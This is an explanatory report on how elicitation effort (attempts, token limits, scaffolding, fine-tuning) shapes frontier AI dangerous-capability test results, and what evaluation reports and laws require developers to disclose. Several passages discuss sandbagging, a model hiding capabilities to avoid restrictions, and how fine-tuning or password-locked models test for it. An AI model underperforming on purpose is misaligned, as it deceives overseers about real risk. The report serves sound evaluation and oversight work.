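# Legal requirements to disclose elicitation effort in frontier AI evaluation reports

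## What is elicitation effort, and why should a report disclose it?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They publish some of the results. A model's test score depends partly on the model and partly on how hard the testers worked to bring out its abilities. That work is called elicitation, and elicitation effort means the methods and resources that testers use for it.

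Suppose a developer tests its new model on forty hacking exercises, having decided beforehand that solving twenty would be cause for alarm. The model gets one attempt at each and no tools, so it has to write a complete attack without running commands and adjusting to the results. It solves three. The developer's published report says only that the model scored below the danger threshold for cyberattacks. That statement is true, but it would also be true of a model that could have solved thirty of the exercises with a command line and ten attempts at each. Readers can't tell whether the developer is about to release such a model.

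*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It points out that a report may not make clear whether a low score reflects a limit of the model, a limit of the elicitation, or safeguards that the testers never seriously tried to get around.

### From a test score to a release decision

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to grave harm. Testers rarely use the harm itself as the test, so they need a stand-in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual process for an existing model:

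1. The developer works out the routes by which the model could cause harm.
2. It designs proxy tasks that should reveal whether the model could take those routes.
3. It tries to get the model to do the tasks.
4. If the model can do them, the developer acts, for example by holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk.

Elicitation happens in step 3. Step 4 relies on an implicit assumption, which Barnett and Thiergart spell out, that if the testers could not get the model to perform, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. In the invented case, the release decision depends entirely on that assumption, and the only support for it is one attempt per exercise without tools.

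Some tests have score thresholds that "rule in" or "rule out" an ability. McCaslin and colleagues give the made-up example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices with a science degree score 60%. Real laboratory work is probably much harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. This inference is sensible as long as the model was answering the questions. If it scored 50% but refused a third of them, it got three quarters of the rest right, and its score no longer rules out expert-level skill.

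A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, and tests can set only a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model breaks into the test server, there is little doubt that it can break into that server, barring leaked answers or lucky guesses. A failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have brought out less than it can do, which is called under-elicitation. Mahran (2026) expresses the standard view in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, writing that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

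The number of attempts alone can change an evaluation's result. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a given exercise on any one try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in fifty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked needs only one success, so the 92% figure is the relevant one for that attacker.

A model's failure becomes informative when the elicitation effort is strong. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published elicitation guidelines that sort failures by how easily testers could fix them. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works nearly everywhere. Examples are software that cuts off the task instructions, a model that refuses on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons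 wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall in between, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, and a fix for one kind of task may cause trouble on another. Under the guidelines, testers should fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success. They should make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on a set of practice tasks, then count any that remain in the final test as failures.

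A failure that persists after this treatment is decent evidence about the model, but still some way from proof. METR described its own recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that its categories behave as described. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. How much confidence a "below threshold" result deserves therefore depends largely on information that the report in the invented case left out.

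### What the effort consists of

Elicitation effort has eight main components.

- Prompting is the choice of instructions and examples that the model receives. Testers may try many wordings, or break a long task into a sequence of questions.
- Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work over many steps. It may, for example, condense earlier work when a task outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once.
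- Tools are what the model can operate during the test, such as a command line, a web browser or a scientific database.
- Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Testers use it to improve the model's performance on the kind of task in the test, or to remove its refusals. A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones.
- The sampling budget is the number of attempts the model gets at each task. It means little without the scoring rule, since the best of ten attempts and the average of ten can be far apart.
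- Test-time compute is the computing a model may use while answering. Testers often state it as a limit on tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write.
- The model version is the particular copy that the testers used: an early snapshot or the one released, with its safeguards on or off. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots are often less capable than the final model.
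- Staff time is how many people worked on the elicitation, for how long and with what skills. In METR's *autonomy evals guide* the hope is that a small team, once experienced, could carry out the recommended procedure within a month. The guide also warns that the result may still be an underestimate.

These components depend on one another. A command line is of little use to a model if no scaffolding returns the output to it, and a higher token limit doesn't help a model that submits its answer early. A report that names one generous setting can therefore describe a weak test. The omitted settings matter because identical models can score very differently under different elicitation, as McCaslin and colleagues stress.

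*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frontier AI frameworks, the published documents in which large developers say how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In one framework it quotes, the developer describes how much elicitation effort is enough, listing fine-tuning, prompt optimization, tools and setups with several cooperating copies of a model, and says that testers should extrapolate their resources to those available to the actors in each threat model. The study gave this passage 75% and called for more detail on what resources the developer assumes those actors have and how much computing goes into the fine-tuning. Without such figures, an outsider can't check whether a given test met this standard.

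### What elicitation guards against

Testers have two separate reasons to push a model hard, and each calls for different evidence.

Other people may later get more out of the model than the testers did. Thousands of users will try prompts that the testers didn't think of. If someone steals the model, or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can fine-tune it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the defence against this "human-bounding" elicitation. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the result is trustworthy if the team has at least as much labour and skill as they do. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is likely more skilled.

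The testers do not outnumber everyone who tinkers with open models. Redwood Research replies that testers can read the same published methods as terrorists, and that a developer can rerun its tests as methods improve, provided the model stays secure on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model if a later test gives a worse result. Barnett and Thiergart also think developers may be able to justify their elicitation as sufficient for assessing human misuse, though perhaps only if testers get more access than the public, such as fine-tuning and a version without safety training, and users have only monitored access.

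The other reason is that the model itself may underperform in the test. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In dangerous capability evaluations, it means that a model "hides a capability to avoid deployment restrictions" (*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). A model may also underperform because it keeps some aversion to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training, or because it imitates how a person would do a task when it could do better by other means.

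Redwood Research expects helpful-only training to remove a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would show up in training and the developer could train against it. Sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tests might never show up there. The suggested remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, which should work if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training reliably penalizes sandbagging. METR suggests that testers check their procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the procedure brings out the hidden ability.

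Mahran proves, within a formal model of testing, that an examinee able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can appear no more discerning than the evaluator, and that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Real concealment may well be inexact, and fine-tuning might remove it. But testers who observe only behaviour could not be certain that it had, so Mahran concludes that a safety argument based on behaviour alone has to assume the model's cooperation. Barnett and Thiergart, arguing less formally, find it unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim of full elicitation when the concern is a model acting on its own.

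A phrase like "extensive elicitation" is therefore close to useless as a disclosure. A reader worried about misuse needs to know the testers' hours, skills, access and budgets to compare them with an attacker's. A reader worried about sandbagging needs to know what training the testers gave the model and why they think it did not deliberately underperform.

### Eliciting, recording and telling

A rule might impose three easily confused duties on a developer: to elicit well, to record what it did, and to disclose it. A developer can test a model well for two months and keep no usable notes, or keep complete logs of a weak test and show them to nobody. In the invented case, the developer probably knew exactly how it had run the exercises, so its readers can complain only that it didn't tell them.

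METR's guidelines ask for all three. After the elicitation, the testers read every run that fell short of the best score and record why it failed. They then state in a report that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues covers only the reporting. A report on a badly flawed test can meet it, as long as outsiders get enough information to see the flaws. This disclosure is useful because readers can discount the result of a test they know is weak. If testers had to elicit well but didn't have to report how they did it, readers would have to take the quality of the elicitation on trust.

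Researchers can omit elicitation details even when disclosing them would take only a few words. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models. Some of these models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether the mode was on or off, though the researchers were in a position to know. The figure doesn't cover developers' own safety reports, but the paper's principle applies to them too: a claim about what a model can do, with no account of the elicitation, is really a claim about one testing setup.

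It also matters who receives the disclosure. A regulator can receive details that a developer would not publish. An outside evaluator, such as a nonprofit or a government institute, may be able to read transcripts or rerun a test. The public mostly gets the system card, the document a developer publishes about a model and its safety tests. Publishing everything is risky because attackers could use a working method for defeating safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers give such details to an independent party and include that party's statement about them in the public report.

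Three sets of rules matter most here: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Code, dated July 2025, applies to developers that sign it. They must give a safety report called a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).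 The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also applies to frontier developers and asks more of large ones. Like SB 53, it requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, as New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows.

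## How much can elicitation effort change a result?

The effect of elicitation effort depends heavily on the model and the task. In recent experiments, changing the scaffolding nearly doubled one model's score, while similar changes by other teams on other tests made almost no difference. So a reader who knows that a test used weak elicitation still can't correct its score by a standard amount.

Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving already trained models and estimated that most of them improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. They ran no experiments, and the models they covered are long out of date. Researchers have since varied single components of the elicitation setup on newer models. Their results are much less uniform, and some changes lowered scores.

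### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 5%, as in the earlier example, that is about 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. If p is 1%, ten attempts will produce no success about nine times out of ten, and testers who stopped there would probably report that the model can't do the task. Yet someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

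The formula holds for one task at a time. Published scores are usually averages over many tasks, and putting an average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. For example, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of 290 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 29% of the problems on a single run. With p = 29%, the formula predicts that it would solve more than 99.99% of them at least once in 32 runs, but it solved 46%.

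The prediction fails because the problems differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5 solves some nearly every time and has almost no chance on others, and repeated runs add little in either case. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

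The correct method is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). Averaging first can only overstate the benefit of repeats. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how the chance that every attempt fails on a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average failure rate across problems falls far more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems dominate the remaining failures. If the share of unsolved problems shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, for instance, testers need four times as many attempts to halve it.

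Extra runs can still produce new solutions. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports running GPT-5.4 ten more times on the hardest tier of problems. The model solved 38% of them at least once, including one that no model had solved before.

The assumption that attempts are independent often fails outside the laboratory. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset from those where earlier attempts affect later ones. An attacker can analyse a copied program as often as they like, but a live login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. The paper therefore allows only one attempt (k = 1) at targets that can't be reset.

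Even when a target can be reset, the number of attempts needed can be impractical. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with published weights, would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

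Repeated attempts also help much less if nobody can tell which one succeeded. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when automatic methods had to pick a final answer without the answer key, the best improvement in accuracy was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when the check on coding problems sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts also produce more false successes. The best number of attempts was often below ten.

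Pass@k suits hacking better than biology because success in hacking is usually obvious. A novice with fifty different laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is right, so pass@50 probably greatly overestimates the danger in that case.

### Token limits

Much of the best evidence on token limits comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular let models run far longer than usual on private hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the limit, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. Even so, a run at the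 full limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, and the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks, however many runs they did.

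McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked whether the pattern holds outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffolding and much larger token limits than testers normally allow. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in only five of those runs did it learn whether its submitted answers were correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit.

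| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

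The software figures look small partly because testers already allow so many tokens. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing hundreds of times more made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain, since it is based on twelve problems and has an uncertainty of 11 points either way.

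The way testers divide a token budget also changes the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved 42% of the questions when they spent the whole budget on one long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, the figure rose to 61%. On FrontierMath, the split raised the average by only about 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with it. A report that gives the total number of tokens but not how testers divided them omits a choice that can change the score by 19 points.

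Letting a model submit more than one answer within a run raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for an exploit, which either runs or fails, but much less realistic for an open question that requires expert judgement.

On AISI's hacking exercises, the returns to larger token budgets had not flattened for any of the ten models in the study, even at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Most models were also still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones, so a limit that was ample for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

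In work for METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the limit for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. That would fit the HealthBench result but doesn't obviously explain METR's, since a model can test software by running it. METR's measurement was preliminary and covered one model in one scaffold, so it's hard to know how far it generalises.

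A flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit. Runs may stop improving because the scaffolding handles long histories badly, or because a cap on time or steps ends them before they use all their tokens.

### Scaffolding and tools

AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffolding for its hacking tasks, changing the instructions, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The better scaffolding also needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate. Readers therefore can't judge a token limit without knowing the scaffolding, since a limit that is ample with one may be too low with another.

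The largest recent effect comes from a test of whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the test's standard scaffolding and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. The score then rose to 95% when the researchers corrected grading errors and removed an impossible task, but that gain had nothing to do with elicitation. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffolding, and the researchers weren't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or detailed instructions that helped weaker models may hold stronger ones back.

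METR made a similar switch and got a different result. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex software beat METR's own scaffolding in only 14.5% of the resamples. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests leave the model to work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user.

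Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that stronger models did not need less help from scaffolding, contrary to a prediction made before collecting any data. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question, on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The gap between the best and worst scaffold reached 28 points for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, but was only 4 to 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

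The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Even 14 points would be enough to move a model across many thresholds.

On coding tasks, the choice of scaffold can have a small effect on scores but a large effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, but tokens per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. Under a tight token limit, that difference in token use could easily become a difference in score. AISI found that the best outside scaffolding added almost 40% to success on a well-known software test in late 2024, and that the gap has since narrowed. It couldn't tell whether scaffolding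 now matters less or whether models had come close to the maximum score.

A single tool can also affect results. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model solved on any run. It was the only model with web search, and some of the problems require obscure knowledge. But when Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a browser for hacking exercises, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful in only 4% of cases.

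### Fine-tuning

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public example of a developer fine-tuning its own model to see how dangerous it could become. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. Before OpenAI published the weights, they trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and removed the refusals from both.

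The biology scores rose substantially after training, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The release version scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure its knowledge. The trained copy passed the human expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

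The same effort achieved very little in hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version got through a simulated network attack without hints. Three further methods, including more attempts, added no more than four points each. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and giving up too early, which training on hacking did not fix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

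This is about as convincing as a negative result currently gets, because readers can see what the testers tried. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that more elaborate scaffolding might have helped.

Training away refusals could damage a model's other abilities and make a helpful-only model score too low. Wallace and colleagues avoided this with mild tuning that cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks, such as a graduate-level science test. Too much training can also lower a model's measured ability. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 33 of its own successful hacking runs. Five passes through the data improved its results on new exercises, but ten made its attempts more alike, which lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in many tries.

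Wei and colleagues also compared several components at equal cost, which few others have done. On exercises from a high-school hacking competition, the model solved 58% of the test set on a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing, they raised this to above 80%, a relative improvement of more than 40%. Refining the prompt after failed attempts worked best, ahead of plain repetition. Fine-tuning was a poor use of such a small budget. These gains apply to targets that an attacker can reset. The model was weak by today's standards, so the ranking may not carry over to frontier models.

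There is also some evidence that fine-tuning can counter sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately make a model underperform, a small number of correct demonstrations can recover the hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports good results from training, but warns that such artificial cases may be easier than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Nobody can yet quantify how much ability fine-tuning would recover in that case.

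### Two honest reports on one model

The token limit can change an evaluation's conclusion. AISI estimated one recent frontier model's time horizon on hacking tasks, requiring an 80% success rate. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose horizon on hacking tasks exceeds two hours. One team tests the model with the lower token limit and reports that it is well below the threshold, while another uses the higher limit and reports that it is well above. Both teams ran their tests correctly, and neither wrote anything false. If the reports leave out the token limits, a reader will probably conclude that one team made a mistake.

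The first team wasn't necessarily careless, either. AISI itself uses the 2.5-million limit to compare models over time, and states in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

Which report deserves more weight depends on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues note that low-budget scores help show what attackers with few resources could do, and high-budget scores what well-funded ones could do. But the second team's average run, at 50 million tokens, costs only about $10, which almost anyone could afford.

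## What must a report say for a reader to judge the effort?

Three of the 28 criteria in STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, concern elicitation. To meet them, a report must state which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were active, and what the testers did to bring out the model's abilities. The standard covers chemical and biological tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

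Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details for full credit. A write-up gets one point if it meets the minimum and includes all or most of the further details, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing if it falls short of the minimum. Graders score each test in a report separately, which makes sense because a developer may work hard on one test and hardly at all on another. They ignore information found only in other documents, such as the paper that introduced the test. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully satisfy all 28 criteria to give outsiders enough to scrutinise.

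### Version, safeguards and methods

For partial credit on the model version, a report must identify which of the tested copies, if any, were identical to the released model and which had full safeguards. If none was identical to the released model, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's. One sentence describing the difference is enough, because there is no established way to measure it.

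Testing a model without safeguards may not show the most it can do. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues see this as a possible side effect of removing refusals and recommend testing both versions.

A report must at least list the safeguards in place and say whether the testers tried to get around them. Alternatively, a developer can show results from a copy of the model without safeguards alongside its other results. For full credit, the report must indicate how hard the testers tried, such as by giving the hours they spent, or explain why they didn't try. It should also show how much refusals affected the test, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused, so that a reader can work out how the model did on the questions it answered.

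The criterion on methods has the most parts.

| | Partial credit | Full credit also asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A brief description of how testers prompted the model | How they designed the prompts, with examples where possible |
| Sampling | The strategy, such as one attempt or the best of five | Sampling parameters, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are |
| Tools | Whether the model had any | A list of them |
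| Scaffolding | Whether testers used any | A description |
| Fine-tuning | Whether testers used any | The training data or method |
| Resource ceilings | Nothing | The maximum tokens or time |

The last row is a weakness because a report can get half a point without mentioning a token limit, even though that limit alone can determine whether a model passes a danger threshold. The report might even get the full point, which requires only "all or most" of the further details.

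The criterion also doesn't require a report to say how long the testers worked on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues do include staff time in their model answer, in which six researchers work for eight weeks. A report that omits staff time leaves out one of the most useful numbers for comparing the testers with a likely attacker.

### Runs and alternative conditions

Two criteria that STREAM lists under model performance also matter for judging effort. Under one, a report should give a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of complete runs behind the published score. With a single run, a reader can't tell a typical result from an unlucky one. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs but reaches 68.8% in its best run, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum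 to be the most informative results in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than the average.

The other criterion covers whether the developer also ran the test under substantially different conditions, such as a different elicitation method, a higher resource limit or another version of the test, and, if so, with what results. For full credit, the report should state whether the published score is the highest the developer obtained under any condition.

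That confirmation is probably the most useful sentence in the standard for a reader worried about under-elicitation. Without it, a developer could publish a score of 3 out of 40 from its first attempt, describe that setup fully, and leave out the score of 14 it reached a month later.

The version of a test can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. SecureBio recommended the harder format only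 after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have followed that advice, but readers of the report had no way to see that o3 had improved on o1.

### What other proposals add

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks for much of the context that STREAM leaves out. An audit card would state the testers' access to the model and their computing, time and funding. It would also say who they were, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. Knowing who the testers were helps a reader judge elicitation effort because 600 hours from experienced hackers are worth far more than the same time from people learning on the job. Developers and evaluators rarely provide this context. Across 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, the average score for disclosing access and resources was 0.35 out of 2.

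An audit card would also state when a result expires, such as after substantial further fine-tuning of the model. It is less specific than STREAM about technical methods, and Staufer and colleagues refer readers to the specialist literature for each kind of test.

Neither format makes a developer argue that its elicitation was sufficient, but Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would. A developer that relies on tests to show that a model is safe would have to publish the assumptions behind that conclusion, including that the testers elicited the model's abilities adequately, that the developer considered every relevant threat, and that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones. The developer would justify each assumption, and outside experts would review the justifications. If a justification failed, the test results would still count as information about the model, but the developer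 couldn't use them to argue that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could then halt further development and some deployments.

They apply the same requirement to tests meant to give early warning. Developers often look for a weaker "precursor" ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. If testers under-elicit the precursor, the warning comes late, possibly after a model has the dangerous ability.

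The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how to do elicitation well. The institute's researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against test material leaking into the tuning data, and look for and fix glaring failures. They also consider how attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, so that they can match a result to a particular kind of attacker.

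Under the protocol, researchers also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The AI Security Institute wrote the protocol for its own staff and doesn't ask anyone to publish the results. Outside readers would benefit from these records too, because a list of ten failed attempts to raise the score is much better evidence of effort than a list of three successful ones.

STREAM was still at version 1 when Reed and colleagues applied it in October 2025. The main additions in 2026 have come from governments. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments on a draft guide to benchmark tests until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The network is a group of governments that includes the United States, the United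 Kingdom and the European Union.

Under the July guidance, evaluators should document every change they make during elicitation, why they made it and how it affected the results, including settings they later discarded. They should also avoid refining prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, which can inflate the score because the prompts may suit those questions and little else. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. If a report doesn't describe the split, readers can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

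This guidance is for outside evaluators and mostly covers what to record, with less on what to publish. It excludes agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although the International Network notes that many of the same practices apply to them. The exclusion is awkward because serious hacking tests are usually agentic.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) introduce a common format for test results and a tool that flags missing settings. They applied it to more than 100,000 published results, most of them unrelated to dangerous abilities. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the temperature or the token limit. A tool like this can detect a missing setting, but it can't determine whether a reported setting was generous enough.

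### An adequate entry for a hacking test

A report that describes its elicitation only as "We used custom scaffolding and fine-tuning" would score zero on STREAM's methods criterion. The minimum for that criterion has five items, and the description omits three of them (prompting, sampling and tools).

The invented developer from the start of this report had forty hacking exercises and a danger threshold of twenty. If it had tested its model properly, an adequate entry might look like this, with every number made up:

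> We tested a helpful-only copy of the 3 March snapshot with all filters off. The released model had three more weeks of training and scores 2 points higher on a public coding test. The copy refused 6 of 400 attempts, and none when we reworded those prompts and tried again. It had a Linux command line, Python and a tool for analysing compiled programs, but no internet access. Our scaffolding was a public ReAct agent plus a step that summarises earlier work when the history gets too long. We fine-tuned the model on 1,200 of its own successful solutions to 300 practice exercises, none of which are in the test. We tried 14 prompts on 20 other practice exercises and kept the best one, which is in the appendix. Each attempt could use up to 20 million tokens, at the highest reasoning setting and a temperature of 1. We counted an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Three engineers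 with professional hacking experience spent five weeks (600 hours) on elicitation. The model solved 14 of the 40 exercises. It averaged 8 with a single attempt at each. It solved 11 under the same limits with the unmodified public agent and no fine-tuning. No setup we tried scored above 14. We set the danger threshold of 20 before testing.

The developer already has this information, and writing it down would take perhaps an hour. Readers can then see that 600 skilled hours is probably more than a lone hobbyist would spend and far less than a state agency could. They can also see that the released model is slightly better than the tested one, so the true score is probably a little higher than 14.

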